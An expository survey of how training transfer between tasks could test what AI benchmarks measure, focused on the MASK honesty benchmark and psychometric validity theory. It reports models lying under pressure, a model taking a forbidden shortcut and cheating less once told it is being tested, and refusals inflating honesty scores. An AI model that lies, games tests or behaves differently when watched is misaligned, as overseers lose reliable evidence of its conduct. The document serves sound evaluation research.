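# Cross-task transfer in training as evidence of what an AI evaluation measures

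## Benchmarks, constructs and the proposal to test them by training

Cross-task transfer is the effect that training an AI model on one task has on its performance at another. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and developers use benchmarks to compare models and to help decide whether a model is fit for release. They cannot directly observe many of the properties they want to know about, such as honesty and reasoning ability, so they rely on scores, which sometimes reflect something else. Psychologists met the same problem decades earlier when testing people, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. If two tests measure the same property, training that improves a model on one ought to improve it on the other, so cross-task transfer is a possible check on whether they do.

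### An honesty score that goes up

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of honesty for language models. It defines lying as stating something that contradicts one's own belief, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. A model's "belief" here means only the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to answer otherwise. The testers ask for a fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the fact has a yes-or-no answer. They then put the same fact into a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. A second language model extracts the position each reply takes, and a program compares the positions. The honesty score is one minus the share of examples on which the model lied.

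Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a test of a coding model on the 1,000 public MASK scenarios. The model scored 44.8% honest, counting only the scenarios where testers could establish what it knew. The testers then rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to tell the model to state its true knowledge and reason openly about any conflict with the request. The score rose to 56.8%, with no change to the model itself. Under the old prompt, the score was 55.5% when the judge read the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. It is hard to tell from these numbers how honest the model is, or whether the new prompt made it more honest. At least three things other than honesty can raise such a score.

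Ren and colleagues say developers often present tests of truthfulness as tests of honesty, when those tests mostly measure whether a model has its facts right. Their benchmark, MASK, separates honesty from knowledge fairly well. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical orderings), while honesty fell (−0.60). Knowledge still affects the plain honesty score, though, because a model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot lie about it, so ignorance raises the score. Meta's model scored 52.6% with such cases included and 44.8% without them, which implies that they made up about a seventh of the scenarios. Larger models hold consistent beliefs more often, so some of the fall in honesty with scale may come from this scoring rule.

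Refusal has a larger effect. MASK does not count evasion as lying, so a model that declined every pressured question would score 100%. Among the tested models that Ren and colleagues list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate of lying, 26.6%, for a score of 73.4%. But no model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27 points of Claude's score came from evasions, refusals and missing beliefs. It is also hard to tell candid refusals from merely cautious ones. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) points out that a tester can count a model's correct answers, but not the questions it could have answered and chose to decline. A model's readiness to answer also affects its results on factual tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often on factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gives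 more correct and more incorrect answers.

The score may also rise because the model recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. Adding one line at the top, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, lowered the rate to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on cheating rather than lying, and peralice calls it very tentative. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's audit of the sister model Mythos 5.2 found internal signs of test awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, and objects that the company gives little estimate of how far this changes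 behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns that safety scores become optimistic upper bounds when models adapt to tests.

MASK's labels are also open to doubt. Ren and colleagues checked their automated pipeline against hand labels on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compared the labels with the verdicts of a language model that read the whole transcript and found low agreement, since the model often classified responses as lies when MASK had labeled them honest. Both results can be right, because the hand labels show that the pipeline mostly carries out its procedure correctly, but the procedure itself may not identify lying.

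### Constructs and validity

Psychologists call the unobserved property a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which a test's scores reflect the construct it is supposed to measure. An employer who uses a test to predict job performance can simply wait and compare the scores with the performance. Anxiety and honesty have no such criterion, so Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging tests of them by a network of expected relations. A theory of the construct implies that scores should be associated with certain observations and not with others, and the investigator checks as many of these implications as possible.

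Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That alone could mean that X measures academic ambition. But suppose X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The ambition interpretation now looks poor, while several predictions of the anxiety interpretation that could have failed have held. Cronbach and Meehl stressed that this never proves the interpretation. They also noted that when two tests that should correlate do not, we cannot tell from that result alone whether the first test, the second test or the idea of the construct is at fault.

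The method also needs people to agree on what the construct is. Cronbach and Meehl observed that if one psychologist restricts aggressiveness to overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the first that it does not. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) shows similar disagreement about honesty, with definitions that range from not asserting what one disbelieves to a broad concept that includes truthfulness, calibrated confidence and self-knowledge. A model that bluffs about the limits of its knowledge could count as honest under the narrow definition but not the broad one.

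Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the idea into a procedure. A test should agree with other tests of the same construct, preferably ones that use quite different methods (convergent evidence), and should not agree too closely with tests of other constructs (discriminant evidence). Both are necessary because differences in people's scores reflect the test's method as well as the trait it measures. To separate the two, an investigator measures several traits by several methods and puts all the correlations in one table.

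The results were often poor. In 1930s data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated only 0.12 with honesty as measured by a word-association test, but 0.74 with classmates' ratings of courtesy. The ratings seem to have mostly captured a general impression of each child. Campbell and Fiske added that what counts as method depends on the tester's purpose, since a tendency to agree with every statement distorts some questionnaires but is what others are meant to measure. Similarly, refusal is the construct in a test of whether an AI model turns down dangerous requests, but a contaminant in MASK.

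Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

### How AI benchmarks fare

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how far the builders of language-model benchmarks attend to construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model cut them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a benchmark. The reviewers then answered the same questions about each paper.

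Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About half (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which is the minimum needed for convergent evidence. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because, when two reviewers read a random sample of 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

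Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, as an example. Its creators presented it as a test of informal reasoning, but solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models score lower on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but doubt claims that extend the result to "logical reasoning".

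Safety benchmarks are worse. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) coded 210 of them by hand for which risks they cover, how they quantify those risks and how their scores relate to the world. They found that 81% test only for known risks, mostly with prepared prompts, and that 79% score safety as a pass/fail rate, which ignores how bad each failure would be. Only 38% tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat these counts as indicative. They also describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy", in which a set of prompts replaces the abstract idea of safety, and a number such as a refusal rate then replaces the model's behaviour on those prompts.

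Both reviews examine what benchmark papers contain, and a test can be sound even if its paper lacks detail. Still, they show that users often have little besides a benchmark's label to tell them what it measures, so any method for finding out what a finished benchmark measures could be applied to many of them.

### Fine-tuning and transfer

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during a very long initial training on text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it has two main forms. In training by imitation, the developer supplies prompts with desired answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. The model tends to pick up whatever the answers have in common, including their length and layout. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training adjusts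 the weights to make rewarded answers more probable. *Rejection Improves Reliability* used reinforcement learning to train models to decline questions beyond their knowledge.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computation, so many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small adapter. LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each large weight matrix it modifies. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of width 16 have about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. An experimenter can train one adapter per task on the same base model and detach it afterwards, which is convenient in a study that needs dozens of trained variants. Ren and colleagues trained adapters to bring a model's internal states closer to those it has when instructed to be honest, and MASK honesty rose by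 6.6% in a small Llama 2 model and by 13.1% in a larger one.

The source task is the task a model trains on, and the target task is a different task on which the experimenter looks for an effect. Transfer is the change in the target score that the training causes. In the simplest case, it is the score after training minus the score before. Transfer is positive if the training helps and negative if it hurts. For example, a model that has learned to decline doubtful questions may lose marks on a quiz that gives credit only for right answers. Transfer is called near when the target closely resembles the source and far when it does not. After training on grade-school word problems, improvement on new word problems would be near transfer, and improvement at finding faults in a computer program would be far transfer. The boundary is a matter of judgement, and an author's conclusions can depend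 heavily on where they draw it.

### Train on one task, watch another

The proposal is to train a model on task A, measure task B before and after, and infer from the change what A and B have in common. Cronbach and Meehl had an early form of it. They considered a retest after a deliberate intervention more powerful than a retest after whatever experiences happened to come between. They also adopted a distinction about coaching from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves both a pupil's intellectual work in school and the test score, that is evidence that the test measures intellectual functioning. If the coaching improves test-taking but not schoolwork, a test that responds to it is a poor measure. Cronbach and Meehl also listed score changes under different instructions, such as "tell the truth" and "make yourself look good to an employer", among the results that limit what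 a test can show about typical behaviour. Meta's twelve-point change from a new system prompt is a result of this kind.

To apply the proposal to MASK, an experimenter might train a model to keep to its beliefs under pressure, using scenarios like those in the benchmark, and then measure how often it admits that its code has failed, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how many facts it gets right. If the admissions become more frequent while the other two measures stay the same, the training has probably affected something like honesty. A sharp rise in refusals would suggest that much of the effect came from caution. The experiment looks for both convergent and discriminant evidence in changes the experimenter produces, rather than in existing differences among models.

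Some existing work comes close to this. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of misaligned behaviour and then scored them on MASK and other honesty tests. The researchers left out one fine-tuned model's result on a benchmark because the model had so much trouble producing answers in the required format. Answer format may be called a nuisance factor, meaning something that two tasks share and that training can change, but that is not the construct. The failure was obvious in this case, but a smaller loss of formatting skill could have been mistaken for a loss of honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) adjusted a model's internal activity as it ran, without fine-tuning. Its three methods, first tried on the paper's own scenarios, raised MASK honesty from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, with smaller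 gains on scenarios about statistics than on plain facts. An effect therefore carried over to a separate test, though a higher MASK score does not answer any of the earlier questions about MASK.

The usual practice, which costs less than training, is to collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks and check which benchmarks give similar rankings. Factor analysis extends this from pairs of tests to whole tables of scores. But models differ in many ways at once, and any two tests on which scores rise strongly with training computation will tend to correlate across models of different sizes, whatever else they measure. Samples are also often small. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with their win rates as the impostor in a game of social deception. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty and about average as impostors, and the paper does not claim that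 MASK predicts success in the game. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the conventional test, and two models from the same family are hardly independent. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because MASK measures willingness to lie and the game rewards skill at lying.

Whether transfer is more reliable evidence than this depends on the standard. A modest standard is that another team, using other models and training examples, should reach the same verdict on whether A and B share a construct. The verdict should also be right. Teams could agree and still be wrong, since they might all train on answers in the same format and find the same spurious transfer. Researchers can check for correctness with cases where they know the answer beforehand, such as two tasks built to share only their format, or one task written in two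 formats. The better method is the one that more often tells these two kinds of case apart.

Transfer and score comparisons can also give different results without either being wrong. If all the models in a sample refuse at about the same rate, refusal adds nothing to the correlation between two tests, yet a short run of fine-tuning may greatly change how often any one model refuses. Conversely, two good tests of an ability that models acquire in pretraining and that fine-tuning barely changes would correlate across models but show almost no transfer.

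## What transfer between tasks can show about a shared construct

### Validity as cause and effect

Cronbach and Meehl judged a test by how well its scores fitted a network of expected relations. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler standard, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because heat makes mercury expand, whether or not anybody has compared its readings with those of other instruments. Borsboom and colleagues concluded that validation research should study how the attribute affects the score rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

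On this definition, MASK is a valid test of honesty if making a model more honest would raise its score. A correlation between MASK and another honesty test is only indirect evidence of that. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) lists three other ways a score could correlate reliably with an attribute. The score might cause the attribute, some third variable might cause both, or the two might overlap in meaning. Barometer readings, for example, predict storms but do not cause them. Among language models, size and training data are obvious candidates for the third variable.

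An intervention can rule out many of these alternatives. Eronen uses a standard account on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, provided that the intervention affects Y only by changing X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds that any suitably external causal process can count as an intervention, even if it isn't a human act. Fine-tuning is external, and it lets an experimenter train two copies of one model differently and compare them. The copies have the same size, design and earlier training, so none of these can explain a difference between them.

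Fine-tuning may change several things at once. An experimenter can't adjust a model's honesty directly, only its weights, using examples that may also change the model's tone, caution and answer length. Cormier and Hagman describe the same difficulty with people in *Transfer of Learning*: psychologists usually can't vary one factor while holding the others nearly constant, as physical scientists often can. So if training on task A changes performance on task B, that is good evidence that something the training changed affects task B, but showing that this something is the construct takes more work.

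### Objections to the causal definition

The definition does not state how much of the variation in scores the attribute has to cause. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, considers a strict reading, on which every change in the attribute, and nothing else, must alter the score. No test of people meets this standard. An intelligence test, for example, has a finite number of questions, so it misses small differences, and motivation and mood also affect the results. On a loose reading, some changes in the attribute must cause some changes in the score, and far too many tests then count as valid. The intelligence test becomes an equally valid test of mood. If intelligence slightly raises income, and higher income leads to more holiday travel, a survey of holiday travel becomes a valid test of intelligence. On the same reading, MASK would be a valid test of readiness to refuse.

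Borsboom and colleagues could reply that the travel survey is valid but very poor, because they separate a test's validity from its overall quality. Larroulet Philippi doubts that anyone needs a word for such instruments, and notes that on their view a critic who thought a test badly biased would have to call it biased but valid. This objection seems right for benchmarks, since people who ask whether an honesty score is valid want to know whether they can rely on it.

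Larroulet Philippi argues that validity depends on what a test is used for, and gives the example of the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which has seventeen questions, some of them about sleep. The scale may be good enough, under certain conditions, to show that depression is more common in one region than another. In a drug trial, however, a sleeping pill would improve patients' scores even if it had no effect on depression. An experiment that trains a model is like the drug trial. A benchmark might rank existing models reasonably well and still give misleading results for a training method that acts directly on refusals or answer length. A transfer study therefore needs better tests than a comparison of existing models does.

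Eronen raises a different problem, which is that many constructs are too poorly defined to cause anything. Patients who report impaired concentration may mean that their minds go blank, that unwanted thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off topic. If these are separate phenomena with separate effects, no single attribute produces the score. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* gives a medical parallel. Total cholesterol combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which contributes to it. An instruction to change a patient's total cholesterol is therefore ambiguous, because the effect on the heart depends on which component changes.

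Honesty could easily be a composite of separate traits. One team might train a model to keep to its beliefs under pressure, while another trains a model to admit ignorance. Both would report that they had increased honesty, but their models' scores might move in opposite directions on a quiz that rewards confident answers. The results would look inconsistent only because the teams had changed different traits.

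Eronen concludes that most psychological tests probably do not measure in the physicist's sense, but can still be useful. This fits a rival tradition in which validity means having good arguments and evidence for a particular use of the scores. Intelligence tests help predict school achievement, and someone who wants only the prediction may not care what causes the scores. The same could hold for a benchmark that predicted which models would later cause trouble. But Eronen points out that a correlation due to a common cause no longer holds when the attribute changes for some other reason. Developers often train models in new ways, and some train directly for better benchmark results, so it is hard to avoid asking what causes the scores.

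Researchers also disagree about whether a cause of differences between individuals has to operate within any of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in 2003 that a measurement model can be causal even if it concerns only differences between people. According to Borsboom (2015), Weinberger objected that, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, a cause in a population must also be a cause in at least one of its members. If Weinberger is right, an honesty test that is valid across models should detect an increase in honesty in at least some model, and a training experiment could in principle show that it doesn't. If it is coherent to interpret the test as measuring only differences between models, it could be valid for ranking them even if no change within a single model ever showed this.

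### Measuring transfer

A plain before-and-after comparison credits A with everything that fine-tuning does, including effects that almost any fine-tuning would have. A better definition uses a second copy of the model:

Transfer from A to B = B's score after training on A − B's score after matched control training.

Matched control training shares the source task's nuisance factors but does not teach the construct. Suppose the source task trains a model to tell the truth in press-office scenarios that reward lying. The control could use similar scenarios, with answers of the same length and layout, in which telling the truth is also convenient. The copy of the model trained on the control gets as many examples and as much practice with the format, but no practice at resisting pressure. Such a control is hard to design because it may teach some honesty if it is too similar to the source task,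 and it leaves some nuisance factors uncontrolled if it is too different.

Psychologists have argued for decades about how to express the difference between the trained group and the control group. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for the US Air Force on testing flight simulators, cites several earlier treatments, including Gagné, Foster and Crowley's *The measurement of transfer of training* (1948) and a 1957 paper by Murdock. Cormier and Hagman count about half a dozen formulas, which can give different answers from the same data. Payne's formula for scores divides the difference by the control group's result. If students who practised in a simulator later average a grade of 10.5 in the aircraft, and students without simulator practice average 8.75, transfer is 20%.

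Another option is to divide by the headroom, the distance between the control score and a perfect score. The choice can reverse a conclusion, as in this invented example of one source task and two targets, each scored out of 100:

| Target task | Score after control training | Score after training on A | Raw difference | Relative to control score | Relative to headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
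| Harder task | 40 | 50 | 10 | 25% | 17% |
| Easier task | 90 | 95 | 5 | 6% | 50% |

By the raw difference, A is more closely related to the harder task. By headroom, the share of remaining errors that training removed, it is more closely related to the easier one. Payne's formula gives the first ranking if the tester counts right answers and the second if the tester counts mistakes, which fall from 60 to 50 on the harder task, a 17% drop, and from 10 to 5 on the easier one, a 50% drop. None of these measures is the correct one for deciding whether two tasks share a construct. It is safest to publish both scores and to choose targets on which the control copy scores in the middle of the range.

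Savings measure how much faster a learner acquires B after training on A. In Payne's example, students without simulator practice need ten hours in the aircraft to reach a set standard and students with it need five, so the saving is 50%. For a language model, the experimenter would then train both copies on B and count the examples each needs to reach a given score. If the control copy needs 400 and the other needs 300, the saving is 25%. Cormier and Hagman warn that better performance on the first attempt does not imply faster learning afterwards, or the reverse. A model may have learned something useful for B but fail to apply it until it has seen a few examples. Savings can reveal this, but familiarity with the format also produces savings, so the experimenter needs the same matched control.

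Payne also describes the transfer effectiveness ratio, which divides the time saved on B by the time spent on A. Five simulator hours that save five aircraft hours give a ratio of 1.0. The amount of training matters more to the question of constructs than its cost. In a transfer matrix, with source tasks as rows and target tasks as columns, a source task with 2,000 examples may appear to have broader effects than one with 200 just because it changed the model more.

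All these measures assume that A and B are different tasks. Schmidt and Young (1986), in *Transfer of Movement Control in Motor Skill Learning*, ask whether throwing a ball 20 metres and throwing it 25 metres are two tasks or one. Throwing it two metres and throwing it a hundred metres are surely different tasks, but there is no natural point where one becomes the other. Even repeated throws at one target vary in length, so they conclude that learning and transfer are ultimately indistinguishable. Transfer between close variants is poor evidence of a shared construct because such tasks have nearly everything in common, including their nuisance factors. It is better for A and B to use quite different methods, as Campbell and Fiske recommended for correlations.

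### A simple model of the gain

A little algebra makes the role of the control clearer. Suppose that training on A changes two things in the model, the construct and one nuisance factor. B's loading on each is the number of points by which B's score changes when that thing changes by one unit. Then:

Gain on B = (B's loading on the construct × change in the construct) + (B's loading on the nuisance factor × change in the nuisance factor).

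Suppose training on the press-office scenarios raises honesty by 10 units and directness, the habit of giving short, direct answers, by 6. One target tests whether the model admits that its code has failed, and has loadings of 0.5 on honesty and 0.8 on directness. The other is a factual quiz whose scoring program often rejects long answers, and has loadings of 0 on honesty and 1.6 on directness. The matched control training also raises directness by 6 units but does not change honesty.

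| Target task | Gain due to honesty | Gain due to directness | Raw gain | Gain from control training | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting failed code | 5.0 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Factual quiz | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0 |

The raw gains, 9.8 and 9.6, are too close for any realistic experiment to distinguish. Only the control shows that the coding test, unlike the quiz, shares the construct with the source task.

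The control training has to raise directness as much as the original training does, without raising honesty. If it raised directness by 4 units instead of 6, it would remove only 6.4 points of the quiz's gain, and the remaining 3.2 would look like a small effect of honesty. If it also raised honesty by 2 units, it would remove an extra point from the coding test's gain and understate the transfer.

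Subtraction also adds noise. Suppose each target has 500 questions and scores are near 50%. Each score then has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points. A true transfer of 5.0 points is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would call inconclusive. Reaching two standard errors would take about 800 questions per target. Asking both copies the same questions reduces this noise because some of the chance errors cancel. But the effects of training also vary from run to run, so one trained copy per condition is seldom enough.

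Even a clear result of 5.0 does not determine the loading, because the experimenter observes neither the loading nor the change, only their product. A loading of 0.5 and a change of 10 give the same result as a loading of 1 and a change of 5. The model also relies on the effects adding up, which they may not do if, for instance, an AI has to be direct before its honesty can show.

The arithmetic also does not identify the remainder as honesty. The remainder is the effect on B of whatever the source training changed and the control training did not. That could be a second nuisance factor that nobody thought of. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a review chapter on training, discusses an old theory that transfer depends on the elements two tasks share, and points out that it is circular to observe transfer first and then infer what the shared elements were. Researchers can avoid this circularity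 by stating in advance which targets should improve and which should not. A prediction that honesty training will affect the coding test but not the quiz can fail, so its success provides some evidence.

### How far a result should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the evidence should change the odds on a hypothesis. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The numbers here are assumptions for illustration, not estimates from data.

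Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that A and B share a construct, and then finds a raw gain on B. Such a gain might have a probability of 0.7 if they share one and 0.5 if they do not, since format alone often produces gains. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, so the researcher's confidence should rise from 50% to 58%. Suppose instead that the gain is larger than that of a well-matched control, and that there is no gain on a task chosen to share only the format. This result might have a probability of 0.6 if A and B share a construct and 0.1 if they do not. The ratio is then 6, so confidence should rise from 50% to 86%.

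The controlled result is less likely than the other result even when the construct is shared, because it requires more conditions to hold. It is stronger evidence because other explanations rarely produce it. The conclusion still depends on how probable a shared construct seemed beforehand. A researcher who began at 10%, perhaps because the tasks seemed to have little in common, would end at only 40%.

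Repeating the experiment raises confidence further if the repetitions can fail in different ways. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, would raise a probability of 50% to about 97%. But ten runs with the same flawed control provide little more evidence than one.

### Where the inference fails

Shared format is the most obvious source of false transfer, as in the factual quiz above. Format can also hide real transfer. If the honesty training had made answers less direct by 6 units, the coding test would have gained 5.0 points from honesty and lost 4.8 through its format, for a raw gain of 0.2. A matched control would recover the 5.0 points here too. Evaluators can also check for format effects by presenting B's questions in a second format. If a gain disappears when multiple-choice questions become open-ended, it probably had little to do with the construct.

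Ceiling effects on either task make transfer harder to interpret. If the control copy already scores 97% on B, training on A can add at most three points, however much the two tasks share. Cormier and Hagman note that a ceiling can also conceal how much a learner has learned on the first task. Two copies that score 100% on A may have learned very different amounts, so comparing their changes on B would be misleading. A floor can also hide transfer. If B is so hard that the model fails every question, a moderate improvement in the construct may not show.

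Training may also bring out an ability that the model already had. The National Academies describe an experiment by Gick and Holyoak in which people memorised a story that contained, by analogy, the solution to a later problem. Few of them used it unless they got a hint that the two were similar. The hint changed only whether they used what they already knew. Schmidt and Young similarly distinguish lasting changes in what a learner can do from temporary effects on performance, such as those of fatigue or mood. Motor learning researchers therefore often let all participants rest before testing them under identical conditions.

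With language models, the experimenter can give every copy the same clear instructions and a few worked examples of B before testing. If the copies then score alike, the source training mostly taught the model to use abilities it already had. Such a gain does not show that A and B draw on the same skill, which is a serious problem for tests of ability. It is less of a problem for tests of honesty, because a disposition is largely what a model does with its knowledge, and bringing out candour may be the change of interest. Still, Meta's twelve-point rise on MASK came from a new system prompt alone, and brief training could produce a similar rise by making the model behave as if that prompt were always there.

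An absence of transfer doesn't prove that two tasks measure different things. If training on task A doesn't change the shared construct, performance on task B won't change either, however strongly B depends on it. A model could improve on A by memorising answers or learning a trick that works only there. Alternatively, the construct may already be as strong as practice can make it. The National Academies give the example of writing with the other hand. Both hands rely on the same knowledge of the words, but practice with the usual hand does little for the other, because the writer already knows the words well and lacks practice only in the other hand's movements.

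Suppose that the source training changes the construct only one time in four. If A and B share the construct and it changes, B improves with probability 0.9; otherwise, B improves with probability 0.1. Finding no improvement should then lower confidence in a shared construct only from 50% to 44%. The same result would be much stronger evidence against a shared construct if another accepted test of the construct, in a different format, had shown that the training changed it. Partly for this reason, trials of cognitive training in people often include several tests of each ability.

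The hardest failure to detect is training that joins previously separate behaviours. Suppose a model's readiness to admit mistakes was originally unrelated to its readiness to decline doubtful requests, but the training examples all show one cautious, scrupulous character who does both. After training on admissions, the model could take on the whole character and decline more requests as well. This effect is real, and a control matched for format and length would not remove it. But because training created the link, the effect does not show that the two tests measured the same thing in the original model.

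Schmidt and Young describe a milder version of this in people. The abilities that a task draws on change somewhat with practice, so in that sense the task is different late in training than at the start. An experimenter can look for such changes by testing after both small and large amounts of training, and by writing the examples in several unrelated styles. If the two behaviours change together only after long training, or only with one style of example, the training may well have created the link.

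### When transfer runs one way

Unlike a correlation, transfer between two tasks can be stronger in one direction than in the other. The National Academies distinguish transfer between tasks of similar complexity from part-to-whole transfer, in which a learner practises one component of a larger task. Unequal transfer may therefore be a sign that one task is a component of the other.

In a simple case, a model's score on mathematical word problems depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, while its reading comprehension score depends only on reading. Training that improves reading by 10 units raises the word-problem score by 5. Training on word problems that improves both skills by 10 units raises the reading score by 10, so transfer is larger from the task that needs both skills to the task that needs one. If the model's arithmetic is so weak that it fails the word problems however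 well it reads, reading practice will not raise its word-problem score, and transfer will occur only from word problems to reading.

The same pattern can arise when neither task is part of the other. The reading test may have more room to improve, or the word-problem training may have included more examples or changed more nuisance factors. The direction can also reverse. If the training word problems are very easy to read, they may improve only arithmetic and leave the reading score unchanged, even though reading practice helps with harder word problems. An experimenter who suspects that one task is part of another should match the amounts of training, choose targets with similar room to improve, and then test the missing component directly. Here, arithmetic practice should raise the word-problem score without changing the reading score.

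## A century of experiments on human transfer and the dispute over what counts

Psychologists have been training people on one task and testing them on another for more than a century. *Reconstructing Cognitive Transfer* notes that they still disagree about when transfer occurs, what people carry from one task to the other, and how. Much of the disagreement is about what an experimenter can infer from a gain on the second task, or from the lack of one, so it applies to language models too.

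### Formal discipline and identical elements

The first experiments tested the doctrine of formal discipline, a theory of education commonly held by nineteenth-century teachers. They believed that school subjects exercise general powers of the mind, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and that pupils can then apply the strengthened power to anything. Latin would therefore be worth learning even for pupils who will never read it, because it trains the mind as exercise trains a muscle. *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (Taatgen, 2013) traces the doctrine back to Plato. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike looked through some fifty books on psychology and teaching and found it in most of them. The doctrine is a claim about constructs, since it treats "attention" as a single thing that many tasks draw on and that practice at any of them can improve.

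William James had already cast some doubt on this doctrine in 1890, when he found that practice at memorising *Paradise Lost* did not help him memorise French poetry. Thorndike and Woodworth studied it more systematically in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). They tested people on some tasks, trained them on another until they improved, and then repeated the tests.

In one experiment six people estimated the areas of about 125 pieces of paper, with drawings of three squares of known area for comparison. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres and checked the true area after every guess. After as many as one or two thousand guesses, they took the original test again, without corrections. Averaging the six people's results gives the following errors, in square centimetres:

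| What people judged | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles, with the true area shown after each guess (the training task) | not comparable | 2 |
| Rectangles of the same shape, without correction | 14 | 7 |
| Other shapes, without correction | 18 | 14 |

People lost much of their new accuracy when the corrections stopped, and more of it when the shape changed. Individual results varied widely around the averages. One person's error on other shapes fell from 28.0 to 5.2, while two people's errors rose. The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the test a second time.

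In other experiments, which used printed pages, five people practised marking every word that contained both e and s. Before and after this practice, they took tests in marking words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A among random capitals. Their accuracy improved most on words with s and p and words with e and r, pairs that each share a letter with the training pair. Another person spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, which cut the time per page by 30% and halved the errors. On other parts of speech, this person became only about 4% faster, and errors rose from 15 to 50. Thorndike and Woodworth also gave three of the tests twice to eight people who had no training in between. These people missed more words the second time but were 5% to 14% faster, so a 10% gain in speed after training may not be due to the training at all.

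Thorndike and Woodworth concluded from these results that practice probably spreads only where the two tasks involve "identical elements". Thorndike later gave the example of addition, which improves multiplication because multiplying involves adding. The two also concluded that "attention to words" and "accurate discrimination of lengths" were "mythological, not real entities", since each phrase covers many separate abilities. They had even found that people could judge one area much more accurately than another of almost the same size.

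The evidence was too weak to support such a broad conclusion. Thorndike and Woodworth tested few subjects and themselves called the experiments rough. Formal discipline is also a theory about years of schooling, so years of Latin could strengthen a child's attention even if a few hours of marking verbs don't strengthen an adult's. But the experiments did show that describing two tasks with the same word, such as "attention", is poor evidence that they depend on the same ability.

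They also considered an easier method, measuring whether people who do well at one task do well at the other. They saw that inborn capacity could produce a correlation without transfer, but they thought the absence of a correlation would rule transfer out. That inference fails if everyone has practised the first task equally, because a benefit that everyone shares produces no correlation.

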